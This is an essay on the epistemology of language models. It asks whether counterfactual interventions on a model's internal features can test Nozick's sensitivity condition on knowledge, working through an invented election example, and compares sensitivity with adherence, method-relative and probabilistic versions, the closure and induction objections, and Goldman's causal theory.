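# Counterfactual interventions on language models as tests of the sensitivity condition on knowledge

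## When a language model is right, does it know?

The sensitivity condition, a proposal from the philosophy of knowledge, holds roughly that someone knows a fact only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Philosophers usually argue about the condition through thought experiments, since nobody can rerun a person's life with one fact changed. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to offer a better test, because researchers can change the internal pattern that represents a fact while a model is running and see whether its answer changes too. This resembles putting a counterfactual into practice, but whether it tests the sensitivity condition depends on how the altered pattern is connected to the fact. Judging that requires some understanding of how a model arrives at an answer and of what knowledge requires beyond being right.

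### From text to answer

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" includes information from "New", and a small neural network then processes each vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector in the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again, repeating this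 many times to produce a long answer.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. Developers give the model the start of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. A later phase, fine-tuning, often uses people's ratings of the model's answers to make it more helpful in conversation. After that, the weights, which store what the model learned, mostly stay the same. The model computes the vectors anew for each prompt, and they make up its internal activity, which shows how it handles a particular question.

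A feature is a pattern in that activity, often a direction in the space of vectors, that stands for some content. Grammatical number is a simple example. After the word "People" a model will tend to predict "are" rather than "is", and Herrmann and Levinstein expect this tendency to reverse if someone edits the vector for "People" from plural to singular. Features are not labelled, so researchers look for them with tools such as probes, which are small separate models for decoding what a vector stands for. Inspecting the weights directly is not enough because, as Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, individual weights generally do not correspond one-to-one to rules. Nor does a neural network hold the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a place where a programmer can look it up, as a database may.

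### Being right by luck

A true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a standard example. John looks across a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal he sees is a dog, but there is a sheep in the field, hidden from his view. John's belief is true, and what he saw gives him a decent reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that he knows. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

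John doesn't know there is a sheep because the sheep that makes his belief true has nothing to do with why he holds it. So philosophers have looked for an anti-luck condition, a further condition on knowledge that would exclude beliefs that are true by accident. Some have required a suitable causal connection between the fact and the belief. The sensitivity condition instead concerns what John would have believed had there been no sheep, and a rival, the safety condition, concerns how easily his belief could have been false.

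To judge what would or could have happened, we consider situations other than the actual one, usually only close ones, which differ little from it. Suppose the hidden sheep had wandered out through a gap in the hedge ten minutes earlier. The field would then hold only the dog, and John would see exactly what he sees now but be wrong. That situation is close. What John would have believed in a much more distant situation, such as one where sheep never evolved, seems to have little bearing on whether he knows anything now. Nobody has a formula for closeness, and people disagree about hard cases.

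### What it would take for a model to believe something

On most accounts knowledge requires belief, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a sceptical argument from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. A model trained to predict text might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps with prediction. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein are entirely open to the possibility that no model has internal states that qualify. They also set aside separate doubts about whether a model's words refer to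 anything.

A model can know something only if it has a state that could be knowledge. We will assume here that models have beliefs in a modest working sense, where a belief is an internal state that meets each of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to some degree: it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used in answering.

Accuracy means that what a probe decodes from the state is mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to be right. It is required because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. But accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very good at telling true statements from false ones, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and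 60%. The probes had apparently been trained to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

A coherent state classifies a sentence and its paraphrase the same way, classifies the sentence's negation the opposite way, and extends to combinations of sentences. Properties other than truth can meet this criterion too. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent as truth. Uniformity requires the model to encode truth the same way across topics, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models current in 2024 fail this criterion, since Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

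The criterion that matters most for what follows is use, which requires the model to draw on the state when producing an answer. Researchers test this by altering the state and checking whether the answers get worse in the predicted way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Such evidence bears on belief but does not establish knowledge, since John in his field also uses his belief that there is a sheep there.

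### Five definitions and a survey

Until recently, researchers rarely required more than a correct answer to say that a language model knows something. In a widely used procedure, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues thought this too loose and looked for a stricter standard in epistemology. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, then asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate their agreement with informal versions on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a 1 or 2.

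| Definition | A model knows that p if … | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p along with everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it and has some rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
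| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it from a cause that aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | the model believes p, and this probably brings true beliefs on relevant related matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so by the strict true-belief definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. But it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked, which is enough for knowledge defined as justified true belief. It also meets the predictive-success definition, because its generalisation about mammals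 is nearly always true.

Fierro and colleagues also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% yes; computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups said that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The respondents were 105 volunteers, about half of them philosophers, recruited mainly through mailing lists, and their answers concern the models of 2024. The true-belief result is also hard to interpret because the survey, for brevity, left out the requirement that the model believe everything that follows from p. The philosophers who rejected the definition may have been rejecting a weaker version of it.

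The five definitions of knowledge listed by Fierro and colleagues don't include the counterfactual condition of Robert Nozick, the philosopher best known for the idea that knowledge depends on what one would have believed had the facts been different. They do cite him, but as a source for justified true belief. Their closest definition to an anti-luck condition is intellectual virtue, which they illustrate with a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge ends up sentencing the right person, but not because of his good procedure. To test a model for virtue, they suggest tracing its belief to training data and checking whether the model can tell reliable data from unreliable, or separating the mechanism for recalling facts from the mechanism for guessing. These are sensible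 tests of how a belief came about, but they don't check what the model would have believed if p had been false.

### Knowledge as ability, and the suspicion of luck

Yildirim and Paul, in *From task structures to world models*, describe a kind of knowledge that would suit models better than the human kind. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. A model that can reliably answer questions about elections presumably has some instrumental knowledge, but that leaves open how any single answer relates to the fact it reports.

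Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that guides the system's behaviour, even though the system does not store the rule explicitly. This requires more than behaving as if one followed the rule. Attributing tacit knowledge is a claim about internal causes, which researchers can test by intervening on the system. In one of her examples, Meng and colleagues edited a model's internal association so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The example also shows how much tacit knowledge differs from knowledge of facts, because the edited structure guides behaviour just as the old one did, but what it encodes is false.

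In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) more directly attributes a model's success to luck. In his main experiment, a model (chiefly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) tried to make computer programs run faster. In each round it read a few hardware measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was slowing the program down, and chose one of twelve adjustments. By his count, 72% of the adjustments helped, but only 41% of the hypotheses matched what the measurements then showed. In one case, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses (failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory). The program ran at most about 1.3% faster, and the rate of cache misses hardly changed. Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck and compares it to a Gettier case.

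These results are tentative. Chacón Sartori acknowledges an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points, and an appendix on a related test reports average success rates of 20% to 33% without explaining the difference from 72%. He also studied only two tasks. In the other task, adjusting a neural network's training settings, the pattern reversed, with 90% of the hypotheses fitting the measurements and 60% of the actions working.

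The word "luck" is also a problem. Chacón Sartori explains the successes by saying that training gave the model rules of thumb that work. If so, the successes are not much of an accident, however poor the accompanying explanations. A cook can have a false theory of why resting the dough improves the bread and still bake good bread every week. Whether a success was lucky depends on what would have happened with a slightly different program or a different processor, which a mismatch between action and explanation does not show.

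### An election

An invented example will make the question easier to handle. Someone asks a model who won the last mayoral election in a certain town. The model answers "Ana Ruiz", and Ana Ruiz did win. Between her victory and the model's answer lies a chain with four links:

**F → D → R → A**

F is the fact that Ruiz won. D is the set of reports of her victory in the model's training data, say a few articles from the local newspaper. R is the feature that encodes her victory when the model processes the question, and A is the model's answer. Training on D shaped the weights, which produce R whenever the question comes up. We assume that R meets the four criteria well enough to count as the model's belief that Ruiz won. F and D precede the question, whereas R and A arise anew each time it is asked.

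The model's true belief might be knowledge, or it might be like John's. Suppose the newspaper, to meet a deadline, had announced Ruiz's victory before anyone counted the votes, the count happened to confirm the story, and that article was the only report of the result in the training data. The model would then have a true belief from a normally respectable source, but it would be right by luck.

A researcher now sets feature R to the value it would have if it encoded that Ruiz lost, leaves everything upstream unchanged, and asks the model the question again. This time the model names Ruiz's opponent. What has the researcher learned about whether the model knew that Ruiz won?

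## What the sensitivity condition requires

What the researcher has learned depends on what exactly the sensitivity condition requires. Its best-known version comes from Nozick (1981), who proposed four conditions that together define knowledge and made sensitivity the third. For a subject S and a proposition p, they are:

1. p is true (p).
2. S believes that p (Bp).
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p (¬p ⇒ ¬Bp).
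4. If p were true, S would believe that p (p ⇒ Bp).

The sign ¬ means "not", and A ⇒ C means that if A were true, C would be true. This differs from the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. With that "if", every true belief would satisfy condition 3, because its first half, ¬p, is false when p is true.

Philosophers usually decide whether such a conditional holds by using a procedure from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) applies it to condition 3 by considering the closest situation in which p is false. If S still believes p there, the belief is insensitive. John's belief about the sheep is insensitive because he would still have held it if the hidden sheep had wandered off, and this would explain why he doesn't know.

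"Closest" is relative here, so for some propositions even the closest situations in which p is false are very far from the actual one.

Condition 4 is adherence. *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* (Adams, 2005) illustrates it with an example from Gilbert Harman. A dictator dies and a newspaper reports it. The next day the newspaper, fearing a coup, prints a retraction. You read the report but miss the retraction. If the dictator were alive, the newspaper would not have reported his death and you would not believe he was dead, so your belief is sensitive. But you could easily have seen the retraction, as your neighbours did, and dropped a true belief. Nozick concludes that you don't know the dictator is dead.

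The Stalnaker–Lewis recipe doesn't work for adherence (condition 4). When p is true and S believes it, the closest situation where p is true is the actual one, so the condition holds trivially. Adams, Barker and Clarke point this out in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017), and Nozick was aware of it. To give the condition content, we have to check whether S also believes p in other close situations where p is true. Adams, Barker and Clarke regard adherence as a valuable feature of some knowledge but not as a requirement.

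In the ordinary version of the election example, the local newspaper reports the result after the count. The closest situation in which Ana Ruiz lost is presumably one where a few hundred people voted differently. The newspaper would then have named her opponent as the winner, training would have given the model a feature encoding the opponent's victory, and the model would not have believed that Ruiz won, so its actual belief that she won is sensitive. Here we imagine a change to the vote, and the reports, the feature and the answer then follow in their usual way.

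If the newspaper announced the result before the count, the same change to the vote leaves the article as it was. The model reads the same words and forms the same belief, which is now false. (This assumes that any correction would have appeared too late to get into the training data. If a correction would have got in, the belief might be sensitive after all.)

A belief can meet either condition, sensitivity or adherence, without meeting the other. Suppose the newspaper waited for the count, but only one article mentioned the result, and the developers' filter for low-quality pages very nearly removed it. The model's belief is then sensitive but not adherent, because in a close situation Ruiz wins and the model has no belief about who won. Now suppose the newspaper announced Ruiz's victory prematurely and fifty other websites copied the announcement. The belief is then adherent but not sensitive,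 because the model would have believed that Ruiz won in almost any circumstances, including those where she lost.

### Why the method has to stay the same

Nozick saw that his conditions, as they stand, give the wrong result in some cases. A grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and can tell that he is well. If he were ill, he would stay away and the family would tell her he was fine to spare her the worry, so she would still believe he was well. Yet surely she knows he is well when she sees him.

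Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. The grandmother actually formed her belief by looking, whereas in the imagined situation she would have relied on what her family said. Condition 3 becomes the requirement that if p were false and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not believe p through M. If the grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill, so her belief meets the revised condition. Nozick changed condition 4 in the same way.

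Some chatbots can also answer either from what they learned in training or by searching the web. If the model answered from training, what a search would have found doesn't affect whether that belief is sensitive. But for a fact like Ruiz's victory, the method must include how the information got into the weights, not just the computation that runs when someone asks the question, because the model's belief could have responded to the vote only through that process.

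### How finely to describe a method

Holding the method fixed requires saying what the method was, and we can describe any method broadly or narrowly. We could say the grandmother used her senses, her eyes, or a look at her grandson's face in good light. Nozick held that methods are the same if they are the same "from the inside", that is, if they seem the same to the person using them. Becker and Black (2012), in *The resilience of sensitivity*, report that critics found this hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, which makes knowledge depend largely on facts outside the person's view. Nozick's criterion is also little help with a language model, because we can't assume that anything seems any way to it.

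A case of Saul Kripke's, which Adams discusses, shows how much depends on the description of the method. Peg looks at a red barn in an area full of fake barns, but nobody there can fake a red one. If there were no red barn in front of her, she would not believe there was. If there were no barn, however, she might be looking at a white fake and believe it was a barn. So she seems to know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn, which is absurd. Adams replies that Peg's method is to go by the look of a red barn. Only real barns in the area have that look, so by this method she knows both things.

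Adams anticipates the complaint that this defines methods too narrowly, just to rescue Nozick's account. He answers that sticklebacks detect the red markings of their rivals, so detectors this specific exist in nature. That shows Peg could be using such a method, but it doesn't give us a rule for finding out which method someone is using. Without such a rule, we could pick whichever description gives the verdict we already wanted.

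Whether the model's belief about the election is sensitive can depend on which natural description of its learning method we use. Suppose the model learned that Ruiz won from one article by a careful reporter who attended the count. Some of Ruiz's supporters had prepared hundreds of posts claiming victory, to be published only if she lost. Had she lost, the posts would have swamped the reporter's accurate article, and a model learning from web text would have believed that she won. The belief is therefore insensitive if the method is "learning from web text", but sensitive if it is "learning from this reporter's article", because the article would have named her opponent as the winner.

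Narrower descriptions of the method are not always more lenient. Suppose the reporter wrote her article before the count, but a dozen other outlets would have corrected her if Ruiz had lost. The belief is then sensitive if we treat web text as the method, but insensitive if we treat her article as the method.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for beliefs that people get from one another. Becker and Black summarise Sanford Goldberg's view that the best description, though not a perfect one, is quite specific and mentions both the speaker and how she formed her own belief. This favours "this reporter's article, written after attending the count". But a newspaper reader usually has one article in front of her, whereas training adjusts the same weights on an enormous number of documents, and it may not be possible to credit a belief to any one of them. The description can also be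 too specific. If we describe the method as "learning from a true report that Ruiz won", the model could not have used it in any situation where Ruiz lost, so we cannot test whether the belief is sensitive.

Anyone testing a model's sensitivity should therefore define in advance what counts as the same method, and ideally repeat the test with more than one definition.

### Where the method goes in the conditional

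Even when the method is agreed, Zhao distinguishes two ways to write it into the condition. If the method goes in the antecedent (the "if" part), we look at the closest situation where p is false *and S uses M*, and check whether S believes p. If it goes in the consequent, we look at the closest situation where p is false, whatever S does there, and check whether S believes p *through M*. On both versions, the original grandmother can know that her grandson is well, but Zhao argues that each version fails in other cases.

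Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she could easily take a sick person for a healthy one. She looks at her grandson and believes he is well, and she is right only by luck. Her belief still passes if the method is in the consequent, because if he were ill he would stay away, and she could not form a false belief by looking at him. If the method is in the antecedent, the test case is one where he is ill and she does look at him. She would then think he is well, so her belief fails, as it should.

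Ernest Sosa devised a case that is a problem for the antecedent version. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and concludes that the bag is now in the basement. The chute has always worked and is working today, so it seems that he knows. Part of his method was seeing the bag go down the chute, and if we keep that fixed and suppose that the bag is not in the basement, it must have got stuck on the way. Ernie would still believe that it had arrived, so his belief fails the antecedent version. His belief passes the version with the method in the consequent, because the closest situation where the bag is not in the basement is a more ordinary one. For example, the chute is closed for maintenance and Ernie never drops the bag.

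| Case | Does the subject seem to know? | Method in the antecedent | Method in the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother with good eyesight | Yes | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Grandmother with bad eyesight | No | Insensitive | Sensitive |
| Ernie's rubbish | Yes | Insensitive | Sensitive |

A defender of the consequent version might say that sensitivity is only one of several requirements, so the grandmother with bad eyesight could fail to know for some other reason. Zhao replies that the main reason for wanting a sensitivity condition was to exclude lucky beliefs, and the grandmother's belief is extremely lucky. If she had no family to reassure her, the consequent version would rightly reject her belief. But her eyesight is equally bad in both cases, so Zhao suspects that a condition that gives different results for them fails to identify what is wrong with her belief, even when it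 rejects it.

The antecedent version seems more useful for an experiment on a model. A researcher can keep the training procedure and the kind of source the same, change the fact, and see what the model comes to believe. With the method in the consequent, the model could pass just because the newspaper would not have covered the election had Ruiz lost, even if the model's way of learning cannot distinguish a victory from a defeat. However, some beliefs that appear to be knowledge, like Ernie's, may fail the antecedent version.

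### Sensitive reasons

Some philosophers avoid part of this difficulty by requiring the person's reasons, rather than the belief itself, to be sensitive. Fred Dretske proposed in 1971 that to know p one must have a conclusive reason for believing it, meaning a reason one would not have unless p were true. Whether a reason is conclusive depends on the circumstances. Adams gives the example of Judy and Trudy, identical twins you can't tell apart. Seeing someone who looks like Judy is a conclusive reason to believe it is Judy if Trudy never leaves Irkutsk, but not if Trudy travels a lot and might be in town, even when the woman you see is Judy.

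Adams, Barker and Clarke develop this into a full definition, on which S knows that p if p is true, S believes p on the basis of certain reasons, and those reasons would not have obtained if p were false. The grandmother's reason is that her grandson looks well to her, and he would not look well if he were ill. What her family would have told her is irrelevant because it is not among her actual reasons.

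In the election example, the obvious candidates for the model's reasons are the reports in its training data. If these are its reasons, the sensitivity part of the definition concerns only whether the newspaper would have published them if Ruiz had lost. One could find that out by studying how the newspaper works, without looking inside the model. Finding out whether the model's belief rests on those reports does require studying the model and its training.

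However, the definition doesn't fit models perfectly. For Adams, Barker and Clarke, a reason must be either an experience the subject has or a fact the subject knows. A model may retain nothing about which articles it learned from, and whether it has experiences is an open question. To use their account, we would have to count training documents as reasons even if the model is unaware of them.

### A probability in place of a counterfactual

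Sherrilyn Roush keeps Nozick's idea that knowledge involves responding to the facts but replaces his counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. She developed this view in her 2005 book *Tracking Truth* and revised it in *Sensitivity and Closure* (2012). On her version, sensitivity requires that the probability of S not believing p, given that p is false, be high:

**P(¬Bp | ¬p) is high**

Adherence likewise becomes a high probability of believing p given that p is true.

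Suppose Ruiz could have lost in a hundred equally probable ways, and in three of them the newspaper would have got the result wrong and misled the model. The probability that the model does not believe she won, given that she lost, is then 0.97, so on the probabilistic version its belief may well count as sensitive. On Nozick's version, sensitivity depends on which of the hundred situations is closest to the actual one. If it is one of the three, the belief is insensitive, even though the model would not have been misled in the other 97.

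Roush's version is easier to connect with experiments, since a researcher can set up many cases where p is false and count how often the model believes p anyway. But the result depends on which cases the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets. The researcher still has to use judgement, now to choose the probabilities rather than to decide which situation is closest.

### The objection from closure

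Becker and Black call the objection from closure perhaps the best-known and most damaging criticism of sensitivity. Closure is roughly the principle that if you know p and competently deduce q from it, you also know q. In Dretske's example, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and believes that it is one. If the animal weren't a zebra, it would be something like a giraffe, and she would not take it for a zebra, so her belief is sensitive. She then deduces that the animal is not a mule painted to look like a zebra. To test this belief, we consider the closest situation in which it is a painted mule, even if that situation is remote. She would be fooled there and still believe that it wasn't one, so this belief is not sensitive. She therefore knows that the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it is not a painted mule.

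A model's belief that Ruiz won may likewise be sensitive even though its belief that nobody forged all the reports to conceal her defeat is not.

Dretske and Nozick accepted this consequence and rejected closure. Keith DeRose called the resulting claims "abominable conjunctions". One example is "You know you are reading, but you don't know that you are not a brain in a vat." Adams answers that such combinations are possible, since a dog can know its owner is home without knowing that it is not a brain in a vat. He concedes, though, that the dog hasn't deduced the second claim from the first, and the deduction is what makes the zoo case so odd.

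John Hawthorne argues that rejecting closure also means rejecting at least one of two principles that are even harder to deny: that knowing a claim puts you in a position to know an equivalent one, and that knowing a conjunction puts you in a position to know each part. "That is a zebra" is equivalent to "that is a zebra and not a painted mule", since no zebra is a mule. So if both principles hold and the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra, she can also know that it isn't a painted mule. In *Sensitivity*, McBride offers Nozick a reply. Suppose you have a headache and, from that alone, come to believe "I have a headache and I have all my limbs". In the closest situation where this is false, your head doesn't hurt and you don't believe it, so your belief is sensitive. But you can't learn from a headache that you have all your limbs. McBride therefore requires a separate sensitive belief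 in each part of a conjunction. The visitor then doesn't know that the animal is a zebra and not a painted mule, even though she knows the equivalent claim that it is a zebra. Nozick has to give up the principle about equivalent claims but keeps the one about conjunctions.

Adams, Barker and Clarke seem to have a better reply, because their account preserves closure. Once the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra, that fact becomes her reason for believing that it isn't a painted mule. This reason is sensitive, because if the animal were a painted mule, it would not be a zebra. The drawback is that she knows it isn't a painted mule even though she couldn't tell one from a zebra. They try to make this more acceptable by saying that she still lacks "contrastive" knowledge that it is a zebra *rather than* a painted mule, which would require being able to tell the difference.

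Roush originally secured closure by adding it to her definition, so that we know whatever our beliefs track and whatever follows from those beliefs. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objected that this makes knowledge much too easy. Another problem is that small chances of error add up over long deductions. According to Becker and Black, she later answered that what we know can be at most one step of deduction away from something we track.

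If closure fails, a test showing that a model's belief is sensitive covers only the proposition tested. Even the most obvious consequences of that proposition would need separate tests.

### The objection from induction

Ernie's belief about his rubbish is an example of inductive knowledge, in which we reason from what we have observed to something we haven't. Jonathan Vogel gives another example. Before a tournament with sixty golfers, Jonathan is sure that they won't all get a hole-in-one on a short but difficult hole. His belief seems to be knowledge, but it is insensitive, because he would still have held it beforehand if they had all gone on to get one.

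Kelly Becker replies that Jonathan and Ernie know only that these things are very probable. This preserves the sensitivity condition, but it implies that we don't know many of the things we ordinarily claim to know, including that the sun will rise tomorrow. Kevin Wallbridge replies that the beliefs are sensitive after all, because in the closest situation where the rubbish is not in the basement, the past was different too and Ernie never dropped it.

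Melchior (2021), in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, argues that induction shouldn't be treated as all alike, because some inductive beliefs are sensitive and others aren't. In one of his cases, Carl has seen many black ravens and infers that the next one is black. If it weren't, it would be a rare albino, but the others would still have been black and Carl would have drawn the same conclusion, so his belief is insensitive. In another case, a lazy examiner throws a die to choose one grade for every student. Rachel, who doesn't know this, hears that many other students got a B, some better prepared than she was and some worse, and infers that she got a B too. If she had received another grade, so would everyone else, and she wouldn't have believed that she got a B, so her belief is sensitive. Yet Carl and Rachel have equally good evidence, and it would be strange if she knew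 and he didn't.

A defender of sensitivity could reply that the two cases really do differ. One throw of the die settled both Rachel's grade and the grades she heard about, so her evidence would have changed along with the fact, whereas the colour of the other ravens is not connected in this way to the colour of the next one. This is true, but Rachel doesn't know about the die, and it is not clear why a connection she is unaware of should put her in a better position than Carl. Some philosophers would say it does, since they think knowledge can depend on facts the knower is unaware of. Melchior considers the mixed results too implausible to accept.

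A language model could be in either position. If it infers that Ruiz won from the fact that her party won the previous ten elections, it is like Carl, and would have believed this even if she had lost. But suppose the town elects its mayor and council together from a single party list, and the model infers Ruiz's victory from reports that the other candidates on her list were elected. Then it is like Rachel, and its belief is sensitive.

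Philosophers thus disagree about whether knowledge requires sensitivity. Becker and Black, who edited a book to reconsider the condition, admit that "the chorus of boos" against it has become deafening. Even a perfect test of sensitivity would not settle whether the model knows that Ruiz won. A critic could say that the model knows this by induction, as Ernie does, even if its belief failed the test, and a belief that passed might still not be knowledge, like the belief about the headache and the limbs.

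The result also matters for another reason. Melchior thinks sensitivity is plausibly unnecessary for knowing something but necessary for *checking* whether it is so. Someone who suspects a mistake in the published election result and asks the model who won is trying to check. A model that would have named Ruiz no matter how the town had voted can't help them do that, even if it knows that she won.

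## How a causal connection differs from sensitivity

A model may have named Ruiz because she won, even if it would have named her however the town had voted. Her victory would then have helped cause the model's belief. On an older account than Nozick's, this kind of causal link distinguishes knowledge from a lucky guess.

### Goldman's causal condition

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that S knows that p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected, in an "appropriate" way, with S's belief that p. He meant this to cover only empirical knowledge, not mathematics.

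One of Gettier's examples led Goldman to his causal theory of knowledge. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing it. Goldman thinks Smith might have known that the belief was true if he had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark.

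In another of his examples, a mountain erupts and leaves lava around the countryside. Someone then removes all of it. A century later, a man who has never heard of the eruption puts lava in the same places to make it look as if there had been one. A traveller sees this lava and correctly concludes that the mountain once erupted. She doesn't know that it did, because the eruption did not cause the lava she sees to be there. The newspaper that announced Ruiz's victory before the count is like the man with the lava, because its report was true but her victory had no part in producing it.

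Goldman counts a common cause of the fact and the belief as a causal connection, so the fact need not cause the belief. Suppose a friend tells you on Sunday that she intends to go downtown on Monday, and on Monday she goes. You seem to have known that she would, but the trip happened too late to cause your belief. Her intention caused both. If she had changed her mind and kidnappers had then forced her to go downtown at gunpoint, your belief would still have been true, but her intention would not have caused the trip and you would not have known.

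The word "appropriate" covers perception, memory, and chains of events that the person correctly reconstructs by well-supported inferences, and Goldman leaves the list open. In one kind of case, a reporter sees that something happened and writes that it did, but a misprint makes the newspaper deny it. A reader overlooks the word "not" and believes what the reporter originally wrote. An unbroken causal chain links the event to the reader's belief, but the reader is wrong about how the chain runs. Goldman denies that the reader knows, and he requires correct reconstruction because of cases like this.

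This demand is hard to apply to a language model, which may have no view about how Ruiz's victory led to its belief. Goldman allows people to forget their grounds. He says he knows that Lincoln was born in 1809, although he has forgotten the encyclopedia he learned it from, because memory preserves what he once properly inferred. A model's weights may preserve information in a similar way, but it is unclear whether anything in training corresponds to the original inference. We leave that question open and consider only whether the causal chain exists.

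### Why the two conditions look alike

Philosophers have offered many accounts of causation itself. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, used the same kind of conditional that Nozick later used for knowledge. On his definition, an event e causally depends on a separate event c if both of these hold:

- If c occurred, e would occur (c ⇒ e).
- If c did not occur, e would not occur (¬c ⇒ ¬e).

Let c be Ruiz's victory and e the model's believing that she won. The first line is then Nozick's condition 4, adherence, and the second is condition 3, sensitivity. When both events have happened, Lewis counts the first line as automatically true, the same triviality that Nozick had to avoid for adherence, so only the second line is left to check. By Lewis's definition, then, the model's belief causally depends on Ruiz's victory if the model would not have believed she won had she lost. This is the sensitivity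 condition in its simplest form.

Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, points out this match and thinks it explains why Nozick's theory gives the right answer so often. Nozick called his theory "no great leap" from Goldman's. Barrington also notes that Lewis considers only the closest situation of each kind, whereas Nozick considers a neighbourhood of close ones, so for Nozick the dependence must hold under small changes in circumstances. Barrington calls this property stability.

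Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, examines a similar property, but his terms are confusing next to Nozick's. He calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in somewhat different ones. When Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, the claim that her throw caused the breaking is fairly insensitive, since the rock would also have broken the bottle in a different wind or a few feet to the right. Suppose instead Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but this link is sensitive because it would have failed if Billy had been away or had not made the promise.

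Woodward treats sensitivity as a weakness of causal claims, whereas Nozick treats it as a merit of beliefs. Both kinds were present when a quality filter almost removed the only article about the election. The model's belief was sensitive in Nozick's sense, and the causal link between Ruiz's victory and that belief was sensitive in Woodward's sense, because a slightly stricter filter would have broken it. We will continue to use "sensitivity" in Nozick's sense, as a property of beliefs.

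Sensitivity closely matches causal dependence, but even Lewis distinguishes causal dependence from causation, so a sensitive belief is not the same thing as a causally connected one.

### A connection without sensitivity

Suppose a freelance reporter attends the count for a website that will run a story only if Ruiz wins. A newspaper run by Ruiz's supporters is ready to print a report of her victory whatever the result. Ruiz wins, the freelancer's article appears within minutes, and the newspaper drops its report because the news is already out. The model learns from the freelancer's article that Ruiz won.

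If Ruiz's opponent had won, the freelancer would have written nothing, the newspaper would have printed its report, and the model would have come to believe from it that Ruiz had won. (We assume that no other coverage reached the training data.) The belief is therefore insensitive, even though Ruiz's victory caused it through an honest witness who saw the count.

This is a case of preemption, in which the actual cause prevents a backup from producing the same effect. Barrington says that Nozick discussed such a case, the grandmother whose family would have lied to her, without recognising it as preemption. That may be true of the grandmother, but in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of part of his 1981 book, Nozick names backup causes as a reason why condition 3 and the causal condition are not equivalent. He thinks that where the two conditions agree, causation is a sign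 of knowledge only because it makes condition 3 true.

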